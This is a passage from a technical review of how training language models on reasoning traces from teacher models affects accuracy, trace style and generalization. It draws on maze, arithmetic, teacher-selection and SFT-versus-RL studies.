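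Shuffling 30% of the sentences roughly halved accuracy at 20 operations, from 83.3% to 43.5%. The model without traces scored only 18.0%, so the readable steps still helped. Those steps relied on values that the model had to find while it was writing gibberish. In one solution, the first readable steps used the numbers 13 and 22, which no readable step had defined. Both numbers were correct. The problem states the 22, but finding the 13 takes two additions. In another solution, the model took 5 from the gibberish where it needed 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer.

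Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not prove that no reasoning took place, and the correct 13 illustrates this. They also stress that validity is different from faithfulness, which they did not measure. The model without traces solved every four-operation problem, so a model that writes a perfect four-step derivation may have found the answer without it.

### Why the mazes came out differently

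Swapped traces raised a model's score from 10% to 83% on mazes, but on arithmetic they did slightly worse than no traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the test problems were hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same 30 by 30 grid. A longer word problem needs a longer chain of steps, each depending on the one before, and a network can do only a limited number of these before it has to write out an intermediate result.

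Irrelevant text barely raises that limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count their upper limits in basic operations, such as adding two numbers. For the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they analysed, the limit is

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to a limit of more than 4,000. Only a relevant trace, with written results to build on, allows much longer chains.

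These limits can't be converted into a number of steps in a word problem, but the accuracy of the model without traces shows roughly where the practical limit lies for a network of this size. It solved 94% of problems with 7 operations, 58% with 10 and 25% with 15. Ye and colleagues found that extra layers help, with narrow models of 16 or 20 layers doing much better on iGSM than a 4-layer model about twice their size. Using probes, they also found that later layers were better at recognising needed quantities several steps away from the question.

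The point at which a model has to write down its working probably won't change quickly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure of how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down. Across open models, this measure closely follows the number of layers, and it has grown slowly in recent years. They define it so that distillation and other ordinary training after pretraining leave it almost unchanged. SFT on traces can therefore teach a model to use its existing layers better, but it doesn't add new layers.

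The explanation fits the arithmetic results well, but it is less certain that it accounts for the maze results. A route through a maze also gets harder to find as it gets longer. Perhaps a network can use the extra tokens of a swapped trace to find short stretches of the route in parallel and join them up. The maze model also had three times as many weights as the arithmetic model, and its traces were much longer. A swapped maze trace still contains some facts that hold in every maze, whereas a list of another problem's quantities is of little use. Nobody has tested these differences separately. A simple check would be to sort the maze results by route length and see whether the swapped-trace models fail on the longest routes.

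### Needless steps and the question of planning

Ye and colleagues took short solutions as evidence of planning, but all their training traces were short too. So Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not. In the salt marsh problem, such a trace would include the walruses.

At 15 operations, 40% of this model's traces had no needless steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on short traces. The 40% overstates how well the model avoided needless steps, because 38% of the problems had nothing to leave out. On the rest, the model nearly always included needless steps. A model's concise solutions may therefore reflect the style of its training data.

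Two results qualify that conclusion. In another run, 90% of the training traces had needless steps and 10% did not, yet 74% of the model's own traces at 15 operations had none. If the model had copied the mixture, the figure would have been about 44%. So it could distinguish needed quantities from needless ones, and the 10% of traces without needless steps were enough to make it usually leave them out. Also, the model trained only on traces with needless steps solved fewer problems with 15 operations than the model trained on short traces (86.5% against 98.8%) but more with 23 (68.7% against 58.0%), and a second run gave similar results. Perhaps its longer training traces prepared it for longer solutions.

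Another test changes only the question in a problem. In every iGSM training problem, the question asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, which nothing else depends on, so a model could leave out distractions by working towards the end of the chain without using the question. If the salt marsh question asked for the salivary glands instead, the last two steps of the solution would be unnecessary.

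Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, 0.4% of traces had needless steps with the original questions and 3.7% with new questions. In a version with more distracting sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model had evidently learned to expect a certain kind of question, since 89% to 97% of the needless quantities it computed were needed for the original answer, compared with 18% to 28% of the needless quantities it could have computed.

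Even in the harder version, more than 90% of the correctly answered problems had traces with no unnecessary steps, so the model usually did adjust to the new question. Puduppully and colleagues' claim that "minimality fails" here is therefore too strong. In an earlier, similar test, Ye and colleagues also found some unnecessary steps, up to about one unnecessary quantity for every two solutions on their hardest problems. They attributed these steps to mistakes in planning, because their probes had often wrongly classified the quantities as needed.

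Short solutions alone are weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on the shortest solutions would tend to write them whether or not it had planned them. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pretraining text with problems of this kind. The model became slightly better at problems longer than those it had seen. To rule out shortcuts, they point to one 11-step problem that the model solved in the fewest possible steps.

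Models do not copy every feature of their training traces. In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added false starts to the iGSM solutions. Before a correct step, the text sometimes began to define a quantity that could not be worked out yet, then gave a marker for going back. With a 50% chance of a false start at each step, accuracy on one set of problems with 23 operations rose from 78% to 94%, and the correct solutions contained almost no needless calculations. When the chance in the training data was 20%, the trained model made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem.

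The false starts varied from one example to the next, like the random digits in the Berkeley experiment, and that is probably why the model did not make a habit of them. Needless steps that appear in every trace, by contrast, are a regular pattern.

The false starts were in the pretraining data, and adding them later was much less effective. When Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on error-free solutions and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on solutions containing false starts, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all the weights worked, but only with about as much data as pretraining. This makes it less likely that a short round of SFT can teach a model to correct itself if it has never seen corrections.

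The best evidence that these small models plan still comes from the probes of the network's internal states. Puduppully and colleagues did not re-examine that evidence and asked only what can be inferred from the trace alone. The probes show that a network holds information about which quantities are needed, but not that it uses this information to choose its steps.

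## The same problems solved by different teachers

The maze and arithmetic experiments changed whether a trace fitted its problem. Researchers can also keep the problems fixed and change only the model that writes the traces. Even among teachers with correct solutions, some are much better than others, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. This suggests that students learn more than mathematics from the traces.

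### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models attempt the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with 4 billion weights, to R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. The researchers trained five base models on each teacher's traces, which made 55 teacher-student pairs, and ran the whole experiment three times with fresh traces. They kept the traces with wrong answers, which made up 14% to 22% of each set.

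The table shows six of the teachers. Each score is an average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, in percent.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
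| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

Three of the five students did clearly better when trained on the 4B teacher's traces than on R1's, and the other two did about equally well with either, although R1 is better at solving the problems. Across all 11 teachers, a teacher's own score poorly predicted how well its students did, and its size did not predict it.

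Four of the five students are Qwen models, so a Qwen teacher may have an advantage. But a shared model family can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B teacher also matched R1 for the Llama student, and another Qwen teacher, with 235 billion weights, did worse than R1 for all five students.

### Rank and surprisal

Traces are commonly chosen by taking those to which the student assigns the highest probability, meaning those with the lowest average surprisal. Yang and colleagues object that the student has little left to learn from a very familiar trace. Very strange traces are hard to learn from, and *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) suggests that a mismatch in style makes exposure bias worse, because small deviations add up over a long trace.

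Yang and colleagues therefore looked for tokens that the student would rarely write but would still consider. They measure this with a token's rank, which is 1 plus the number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a whole trace is

ratio = Σₜ min(rankₜ, 100) / Σₜ surprisalₜ

and a lower ratio is better. The limit of 100 stops a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum.

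In Dana's trace, for example, the student gave "many" a probability of 0.90 after "Too", and then gave the full stop 0.50. The surprisals of these two tokens add up to 0.80. Suppose both had rank 1. The table shows the ratio for these tokens and a third, "Reject". The ranks and the values for "Reject" are invented.

| Third token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio for the three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
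| Try | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 3 / 1.31 = 2.3 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 | 6 / 3.79 = 1.6 |
| Reject | 0.0005 | 60 | 7.60 | 62 / 8.40 = 7.4 |

The student would have written "Try" anyway. "Reject" is so far down the student's ranking of possible next tokens that it is unlike what the student usually writes. "Wait" has the best ratio because it is improbable but still ranks near the top.

Real traces show the same trade-off. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B before training. Magistral-Small is a 24B model from the French company Mistral.

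| Teacher | Average rank | Average surprisal | Ratio | Student's score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2.28 | 0.82 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.87 | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.48 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 1.71 | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.56 | 1.24 | 3.69 | 40.7 |

Magistral's traces were the most familiar, but they did not produce the best student. To test the ratio more generally, the researchers ranked the 11 teachers for each student, once by ratio and once by the student's score after training. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely. The average correlation was 0.86 for the ratio (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone.

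The 0.86 is probably somewhat too high. It depends on the limit of 100, and falls to 0.70 with a limit of 50 or no limit. With only 11 teachers, a measure can easily overfit.

It is also less clear that the ratio measures how well a particular teacher suits a particular student. The correlation was still 0.79 when the researchers used Qwen3-14B to calculate every ratio, regardless of which student they were going to train. So the ratio mostly reflects whether a teacher's traces suit students in general.

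The ratio was still useful for choosing data. For each problem, the researchers had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio for the student being trained. Qwen3-14B scored 78.6% after training on these traces, compared with 70.2% for randomly chosen traces and 77.4% for traces from the best single teacher. QwQ-32B wrote between 45% and 77% of the chosen traces for every student, which again suggests that one teacher suits most students. Removing traces with wrong answers before choosing did not help.

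Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, argue that a trace can fit a student well and still be slow to learn from. They choose traces by how fast the student's loss should fall at the start of training. For very small training steps, the loss L falls at the rate ρL, where

ρ = (length of the gradient)² / L

Calculating the full gradient for every trace takes a lot of computation, so they estimate it from the differences between the student's probabilities and the targets, the same differences that gave "Wait" its push of 0.95. They report that this method gave better results than the selection methods they compared it with.

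### Half a million problems, and the opposite result

In April 2026, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reported that GPT-OSS-120B was a better teacher than R1, although in January it had looked like one of the worst available. The researchers collected about 500,000 mathematics problems, used traces from R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B that all reached the right answer, and trained four base models on each teacher's traces. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and HMMT 2025.

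| Student | R1 traces (%) | GPT-OSS traces (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 | 5.3 |

The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on R1's traces and at about 0.6 on GPT-OSS's. The students trained on R1's traces had learned to imitate their teacher much more closely, but they solved fewer problems than the students trained on GPT-OSS's.

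The researchers tested two simple explanations for the gap. The first was that the R1 students had stopped training too early, but training for up to 4,500 steps did not close the gap. The second was that R1's students write long answers and reach the token limit before finishing. The tests had cut answers off at about 32,000 tokens, so the researchers raised the limit to 96,000. Qwen2.5-7B's score after training on R1's traces rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, so the old limit had lowered its score considerably, but students trained on GPT-OSS traces still did better.

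### Why the loss was lower on R1's traces

A low average loss can mean that the student has learned the difficult parts of a trace, or that the trace has few difficult parts. The researchers looked at Qwen3-8B's loss on individual tokens to tell which. Before training, about 55% of the tokens in R1's traces had a loss under 0.1, meaning the student gave them a probability above 0.90. After training, about 75% did. GPT-OSS's traces had a larger share of hard tokens.

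The hard tokens were mostly words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in R1's traces and "Thus", "yields" and "Check" in GPT-OSS's. Training reduced the average loss on a selection of these words from 3.54 to 1.53 for R1 and from 4.08 to 1.78 for GPT-OSS. This means the typical probability the student gave them rose from about 3% to 22% for R1 and from about 2% to 17% for GPT-OSS.

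The two sets of words were therefore about equally hard to learn, and the researchers conclude that the easy tokens in R1's traces lower their average loss. If every hard token has a loss of 1.6 and every easy one 0.05, a trace with 10% hard tokens averages 0.21 and one with 35% averages 0.59, even though the student handles each kind of token equally well in both. However, the researchers picked the words themselves, so their comparison illustrates the effect more than it measures its size.

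*Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason for a low loss. One of its student models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2-Base, started with a very low loss on R1's traces and hardly improved, because Nvidia had already included traces from R1 in the model's earlier training. Similar earlier training could explain why Qwen3-8B had the lower loss on R1's traces, but it can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B did, since that model came out before R1.

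A low loss before training may still be a useful sign of a good teacher. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher reword some problems and picks the one whose wording gives the untrained student the lowest loss. Teachers picked this way produced the best students. Because the test uses questions rather than solutions, it measures how familiar the teacher's language is to the student, without the effect of the thousands of routine calculations in solutions.

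### Branching that the student inherits

To compare how the two teachers work, the researchers took 100 problems and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label every step in both sets of traces. A step was roughly a sentence. The four labels were:

- Propose: suggest a new idea or another approach
- Deduce: draw a consequence or do a calculation
- Verify: check something
- Backtrack: give up on an approach

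| | R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose (%) | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| Steps that deduce (%) | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 0.53 | 0.34 |

These figures work out to about 87 proposals per trace for R1 and 25 for GPT-OSS. R1 is more likely than not to make another proposal before following up the last one.

Qwen3-8B picked up the same habit from R1's traces. On AIME 2024, it was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on them than after training on GPT-OSS's traces. One test problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60 degrees and asks about a point where the original and rotated curves meet. The R1-trained student considers solving it numerically, then looking for a point that the rotation leaves in place, then a point at 60 degrees from the axis, all without calculating anything. A little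 later it starts guessing from the required form of the answer.

The labels agreed with human labels in 92.5% of 200 cases. But the labelling instructions listed "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as signs of a proposal, so the counts partly reflect word choice. A writer who puts "perhaps" before an ordinary deduction would seem to branch more.

Both teachers answered all of these problems correctly, so solving them did not require 87 proposals. The student's branching comes from R1 in particular and is not evidence of a general, human-like way of reasoning.

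Two further experiments tested whether the branching does harm. In one, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained new students. Those trained on GPT-OSS traces lost far more accuracy than those trained on R1 traces, whose scores even rose on a few tests. This fits the idea that many of R1's steps lead nowhere, but it would also happen if R1 repeated its results, as long traces often do. The experiment shows that R1's traces contain a lot of material the students don't need, but it doesn't show that branching causes the lower scores.

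In the other, more direct experiment, the researchers calculated the share of steps in each R1 trace that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". They then trained students on either the half of the traces with the lowest shares or the half with the highest.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 57.4 | 49.5 |
| Half with the fewest branching words | 59.6 | 50.7 |
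| Half with the most branching words | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| All except the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| All GPT-OSS traces | 62.7 | 54.6 |

Students trained on only the half of the traces that branched less did better than students trained on all of them. The largest average gain was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the longer answer limit and only the worst 10% of traces removed. Removing the longest traces lowered scores considerably, so length was not the problem. Scores fell perhaps because the longest traces belong to the hardest problems.

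Keeping only the half of R1's traces with less branching closed about two fifths of the gap to GPT-OSS for Qwen3-8B and about a quarter for Qwen2.5-7B. So branching seems to be one of several reasons why R1's traces did worse here. The two halves may also contain different kinds of problems, because a teacher is likely to write "perhaps" more often when it is stuck.

This result can be reconciled with the success of the student trained on 920 AIME traces, which appeared to come from its changes of approach. That student started from a base model that hardly ever reconsidered anything, so it could benefit from learning to change course even if doing so too often can hurt performance.

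### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both used the same version of R1. In the January study, R1's traces beat GPT-OSS's by 6.6 and 12.9 points. In the April study, GPT-OSS's traces led by 5.1 and 21.0 points. Slightly different tests can't explain a reversal this large.

Shmidman and colleagues had already made a third comparison, on 242,000 problems that both teachers solved. R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and GPT-OSS's about 3,500. The team trained Nemotron and Mistral-Nemo, an older model that also has 12 billion weights. The table shows pass@8 and the average answer length.

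| Student and test | GPT-OSS traces (%) | R1 traces (%) | Tokens after GPT-OSS | Tokens after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron, MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |
| Nemotron, GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |

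Each student scored about the same whichever teacher's traces it was trained on. The only sizeable difference, on AIME 2025, was two problems out of 30, and many of Mistral-Nemo's longer answers must have hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. But the students' answers did follow their teachers' in length, even on GSM8K's easy word problems. Nemotron had already been trained on R1's long traces, but training on GPT-OSS's traces shortened its answers by more than half.

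The three studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shmidman and colleagues | *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 5,000 | 242,000 | About 500,000 |
| Wrong answers removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| What both teachers' students had in common | Number of passes through the data | Number of tokens | Number of training steps, approximately |
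| Peak learning rate for 7B and 8B students | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Better teacher | R1 | About level | GPT-OSS |

No experiment has tested which of these differences is responsible, but the amount of training text seems the most likely explanation. In the January study, every 7B and 8B student went through its 5,000 traces ten times. R1's traces averaged 12,078 tokens and GPT-OSS's 2,552, so R1's students trained on about 600 million tokens and GPT-OSS's on about 130 million.

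Shmidman and colleagues trained both kinds of student on 11.5 billion tokens, which is about three passes through R1's traces and about 14 through GPT-OSS's. In the April study, Qwen2.5-7B trained for 1,836 steps on R1's traces and 1,750 on GPT-OSS's, with 128 sequences of up to 32,768 tokens in each step. If the sequences were full, each student processed more than 7 billion tokens, and the one trained on GPT-OSS's shorter traces went through them several times. If each sequence held only one trace, R1's students would again have had more text, and this explanation would fail. But more than half of the 500,000 traces would then have gone unused, which seems unlikely.

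The other January teachers also fit this account. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote by far the shortest traces, all averaging under 4,000 tokens, and were the three worst teachers for four of the five students. Their traces also had the highest surprisal, so the January results can't separate the effect of short traces from the effect of unfamiliar ones.

An unfamiliar style may itself make traces harder to learn from when data are scarce. A student trained on 5,000 examples might not adapt to the odd phrasing of GPT-OSS, such as "Check no extra trick" in one trace from the 20B version. With 500,000 examples, it might adapt and then benefit from the tighter reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B needed more than 5,000 examples. Its best score in the January study with a set of that size was 28.5%, but it reached 41.5% when Yang and colleagues trained it on 55,000 traces from all 11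 teachers. The higher learning rate in the April study could also have helped students adapt to an unfamiliar style.

The remaining differences look less important. In the January study, 85% of R1's answers and 80% of GPT-OSS's were correct. That gap is too small to explain much, especially since removing wrong answers did not help. The January study used GPT-OSS at its high-effort setting and Shmidman and colleagues used the default, but the high-effort traces were shorter, presumably because the two studies used different problems.

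If this account is right, the rank-surprisal ratio shows which traces work best in a small training set. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it ranks R1 above GPT-OSS. That ranking was correct with 5,000 problems and wrong with 500,000. Training one student on increasingly large sets of traces from each teacher, with equal numbers of tokens, would show whether the better teacher changes and at what size.

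### Small students and strong teachers

The student's size may also determine which traces it can learn from. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote a long trace for each problem, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote a short solution.

The five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer all scored higher after training on the short solutions, while the five with 7 billion or more all scored higher after training on the long traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2% on five tests after training on short solutions and 27.0% after long traces. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 59.3% and 73.0%. The words whose ranks changed most in training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let", so a small student could learn the style of a long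 trace without gaining accuracy.

Size is probably not the main limit. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general 1.5B model, which suggests that the small students lacked knowledge. They also trained for only two passes through the data. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from long traces with about 800,000 samples. As with GPT-OSS's traces, a student that fails to learn from a few thousand difficult examples may succeed with many more.

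Mixing long and short traces also helped. Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.3% when trained on long traces, 43.4% on short ones, and 45.9% on a mixture with one long trace for every four short ones.

### Traces in the student's own style

A model's most familiar teacher is itself. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the traces of models that could already reason. They had a model write traces for 1,000 problems, cut many of the traces down to the part a simpler model needed to find the answer, and trained the original model on the result. In one comparison, they used traces from R1 instead.

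| Training data | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| The model's own traces, shortened | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| R1's traces | 43.3 | 26.7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from its own traces than from those of a stronger model, because it does not have to adopt a new style at the same time. The evidence for this is weak. Each test has 30 problems, so the model trained on its own traces leads by two problems on AIME and eight on HMMT. The paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, give only 32.7% on HMMT for what appears to be the same model and method, which would remove most of the larger lead. On AIME, both kinds of training made the model much worse than it was before. The researchers had also shortened the model's own traces, so the two sets may differ in ways other than which model wrote them.

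Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, kept the answers fixed as well as the questions. The training set had 5,000 examples of programming work by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. One student, built from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on Fable's traces and answers. Another trained on the same answers, but a Qwen model had written new traces leading up to them in the Qwen family's style.

The second student solved more problems on two sets of short programming tasks: six more on HumanEval+ (68.3% against 64.6%) and 27 more on MBPP+ (59.5% against 52.4%). Wang attributes this to students learning more easily from reasoning in a familiar style, which would also fit the gains from having a model paraphrase human solutions.

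The result needs independent replication. Wang is the only author, offers the method as a data service, and trained each student once. The lead on MBPP+ held at all five checkpoints tested during training. On HumanEval+, the student trained on Fable's own traces was ten points ahead at the second checkpoint, and its score later fell by half before recovering. The new traces may also differ in more than style. Their writer knew the answer in advance, so they may contain fewer dead ends. A better test of style alone would have a model rewrite Fable's traces sentence by sentence, keeping every step and false start.

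## What changes outside the trained subject

Most of the experiments so far tested students on the kind of problem their traces covered. But SFT adjusts weights that a model uses for everything it writes, so training on mathematics can also change how a student programs, follows instructions and responds to harmful requests. A student may also pick up preferences unrelated to the problems.

### The claim that SFT only memorises

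*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes the influential claim that SFT leads a model to memorise its training examples, while RL teaches it rules that carry over to new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues reached this conclusion by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changing the tasks' rules.

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to make 24 using each card's number once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a jack, 2, 3 and 4, for example, the old rule allows 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 = 24. Under the new rule the same calculation gives 25, so the model needs something like 4 × (11 − 3 − 2).

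In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives success rates, in percent, under the changed rules. For navigation, each move is scored separately.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
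|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

A score of 1.3% is well below what random moves would earn, so the model was probably still answering in compass directions. SFT had made those answers so probable that the new instruction no longer changed them. This failure is narrower than an inability to learn anything general. RL also gained little on the card task, and it needed an initial round of SFT to stabilize the output format.

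Neither task used long traces from a reasoning model. A student that has practised working through a problem might cope better with a change.

### Scores that fall before they rise

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models with plain SFT, using only reasoning traces for 20,480 mathematics problems, and tested them on other subjects throughout training. Qwen3-32B wrote the traces, and a program kept only those with correct answers.

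They first repeated the short training used in an earlier study that had found little transfer. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but its score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%. Its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies obey instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. On their own, these results would support Chu and colleagues' conclusion.

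The researchers then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps. The table shows averages over three runs, in percent except for the last column.

| Training steps | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
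| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Every score fell sharply by step 20 and ended above its starting point. At step 20 the student had learned to start a long trace but not to finish one, which seems to explain the drop. Its answers averaged 23,300 tokens (last column), and the tests cut answers off at 32,768, so many must have run out of room before reaching a conclusion.

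On one geometry problem, for example, the student at training step 40 derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

Repeating training examples can improve transfer, which suggests that memorisation is not the main danger. Ren and colleagues compared two runs with the same number of steps and examples per step. One went through about 2,500 problems eight times and scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while the other went through all 20,480 problems once and scored 46.8%. Even with 16 passes, most scores held steady or improved as long as the learning rate fell during training. When the rate stayed constant, some scores outside mathematics fell towards the end. Doubling that constant rate lowered scores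 broadly, even in mathematics, and made answers longer again.

Transfer also worked from programming to mathematics. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on a similar number of programming traces raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% it reached with mathematics traces.

Some other models recovered less fully. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 7.8% to 0.2% on LiveCodeBench and then rose to 43.8%, but on IFEval it fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and never regained its starting score. Long training on mathematics traces therefore seems to improve other kinds of reasoning more reliably than it improves instruction following.

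The researchers also trained the 14B model using RL on the same questions, with the same number of updates. The RL model reached at most 51.2% on GPQA Diamond and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, well below the SFT student. The researchers do not conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL depends heavily on its settings. The RL model also had no teacher. Still, the result contradicts any simple rule that RL generalises and SFT doesn't.

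Training on the same 20,480 traces lowered the student's science score at step 20 but raised it by step 640, and nobody could have predicted either result just by reading the traces.

### What the traces contribute

To find out what in the data produced the gains, Ren and colleagues trained the same models on three other datasets. The first kept the teacher's final written-up solutions but removed the thinking before them. The second paired the same questions with human solutions from the public NuminaMath collection, which are short and often skip steps. The third contained long traces for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores in percent. The paper gives two GPQA Diamond scores for the untrained model, and the table uses the higher one.

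| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, without traces | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

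Training on the human solutions hurt performance well beyond mathematics, nearly halving the programming score. Researchers who train on such solutions could easily mistake a fault in the data for an effect of SFT.

The most informative result comes from Countdown, a game that involves only basic arithmetic. Its traces can't teach geometry or chemistry, yet training on them nearly tripled the student's AIME score and raised its science score by nine points. The student must have learned something more general, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Some of the gain may come from writing longer answers, since the maze experiments showed that even irrelevant text can help. A run with shuffled Countdown traces would help to separate these two effects.

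The base model had to be good enough to use those habits. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same Countdown training. Ren and colleagues suggest that a habit of searching helps a model little if it lacks the knowledge that the search requires.

Model size had a similar effect within one family. After 640 steps of training on the mathematics traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500. Its GPQA answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens. On one problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit. Training on the same solutions without traces raised its GPQA score to 27.1%. The model trained on traces did improve from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so Ren and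 colleagues overstate the case when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test.

### One teacher, with and without traces

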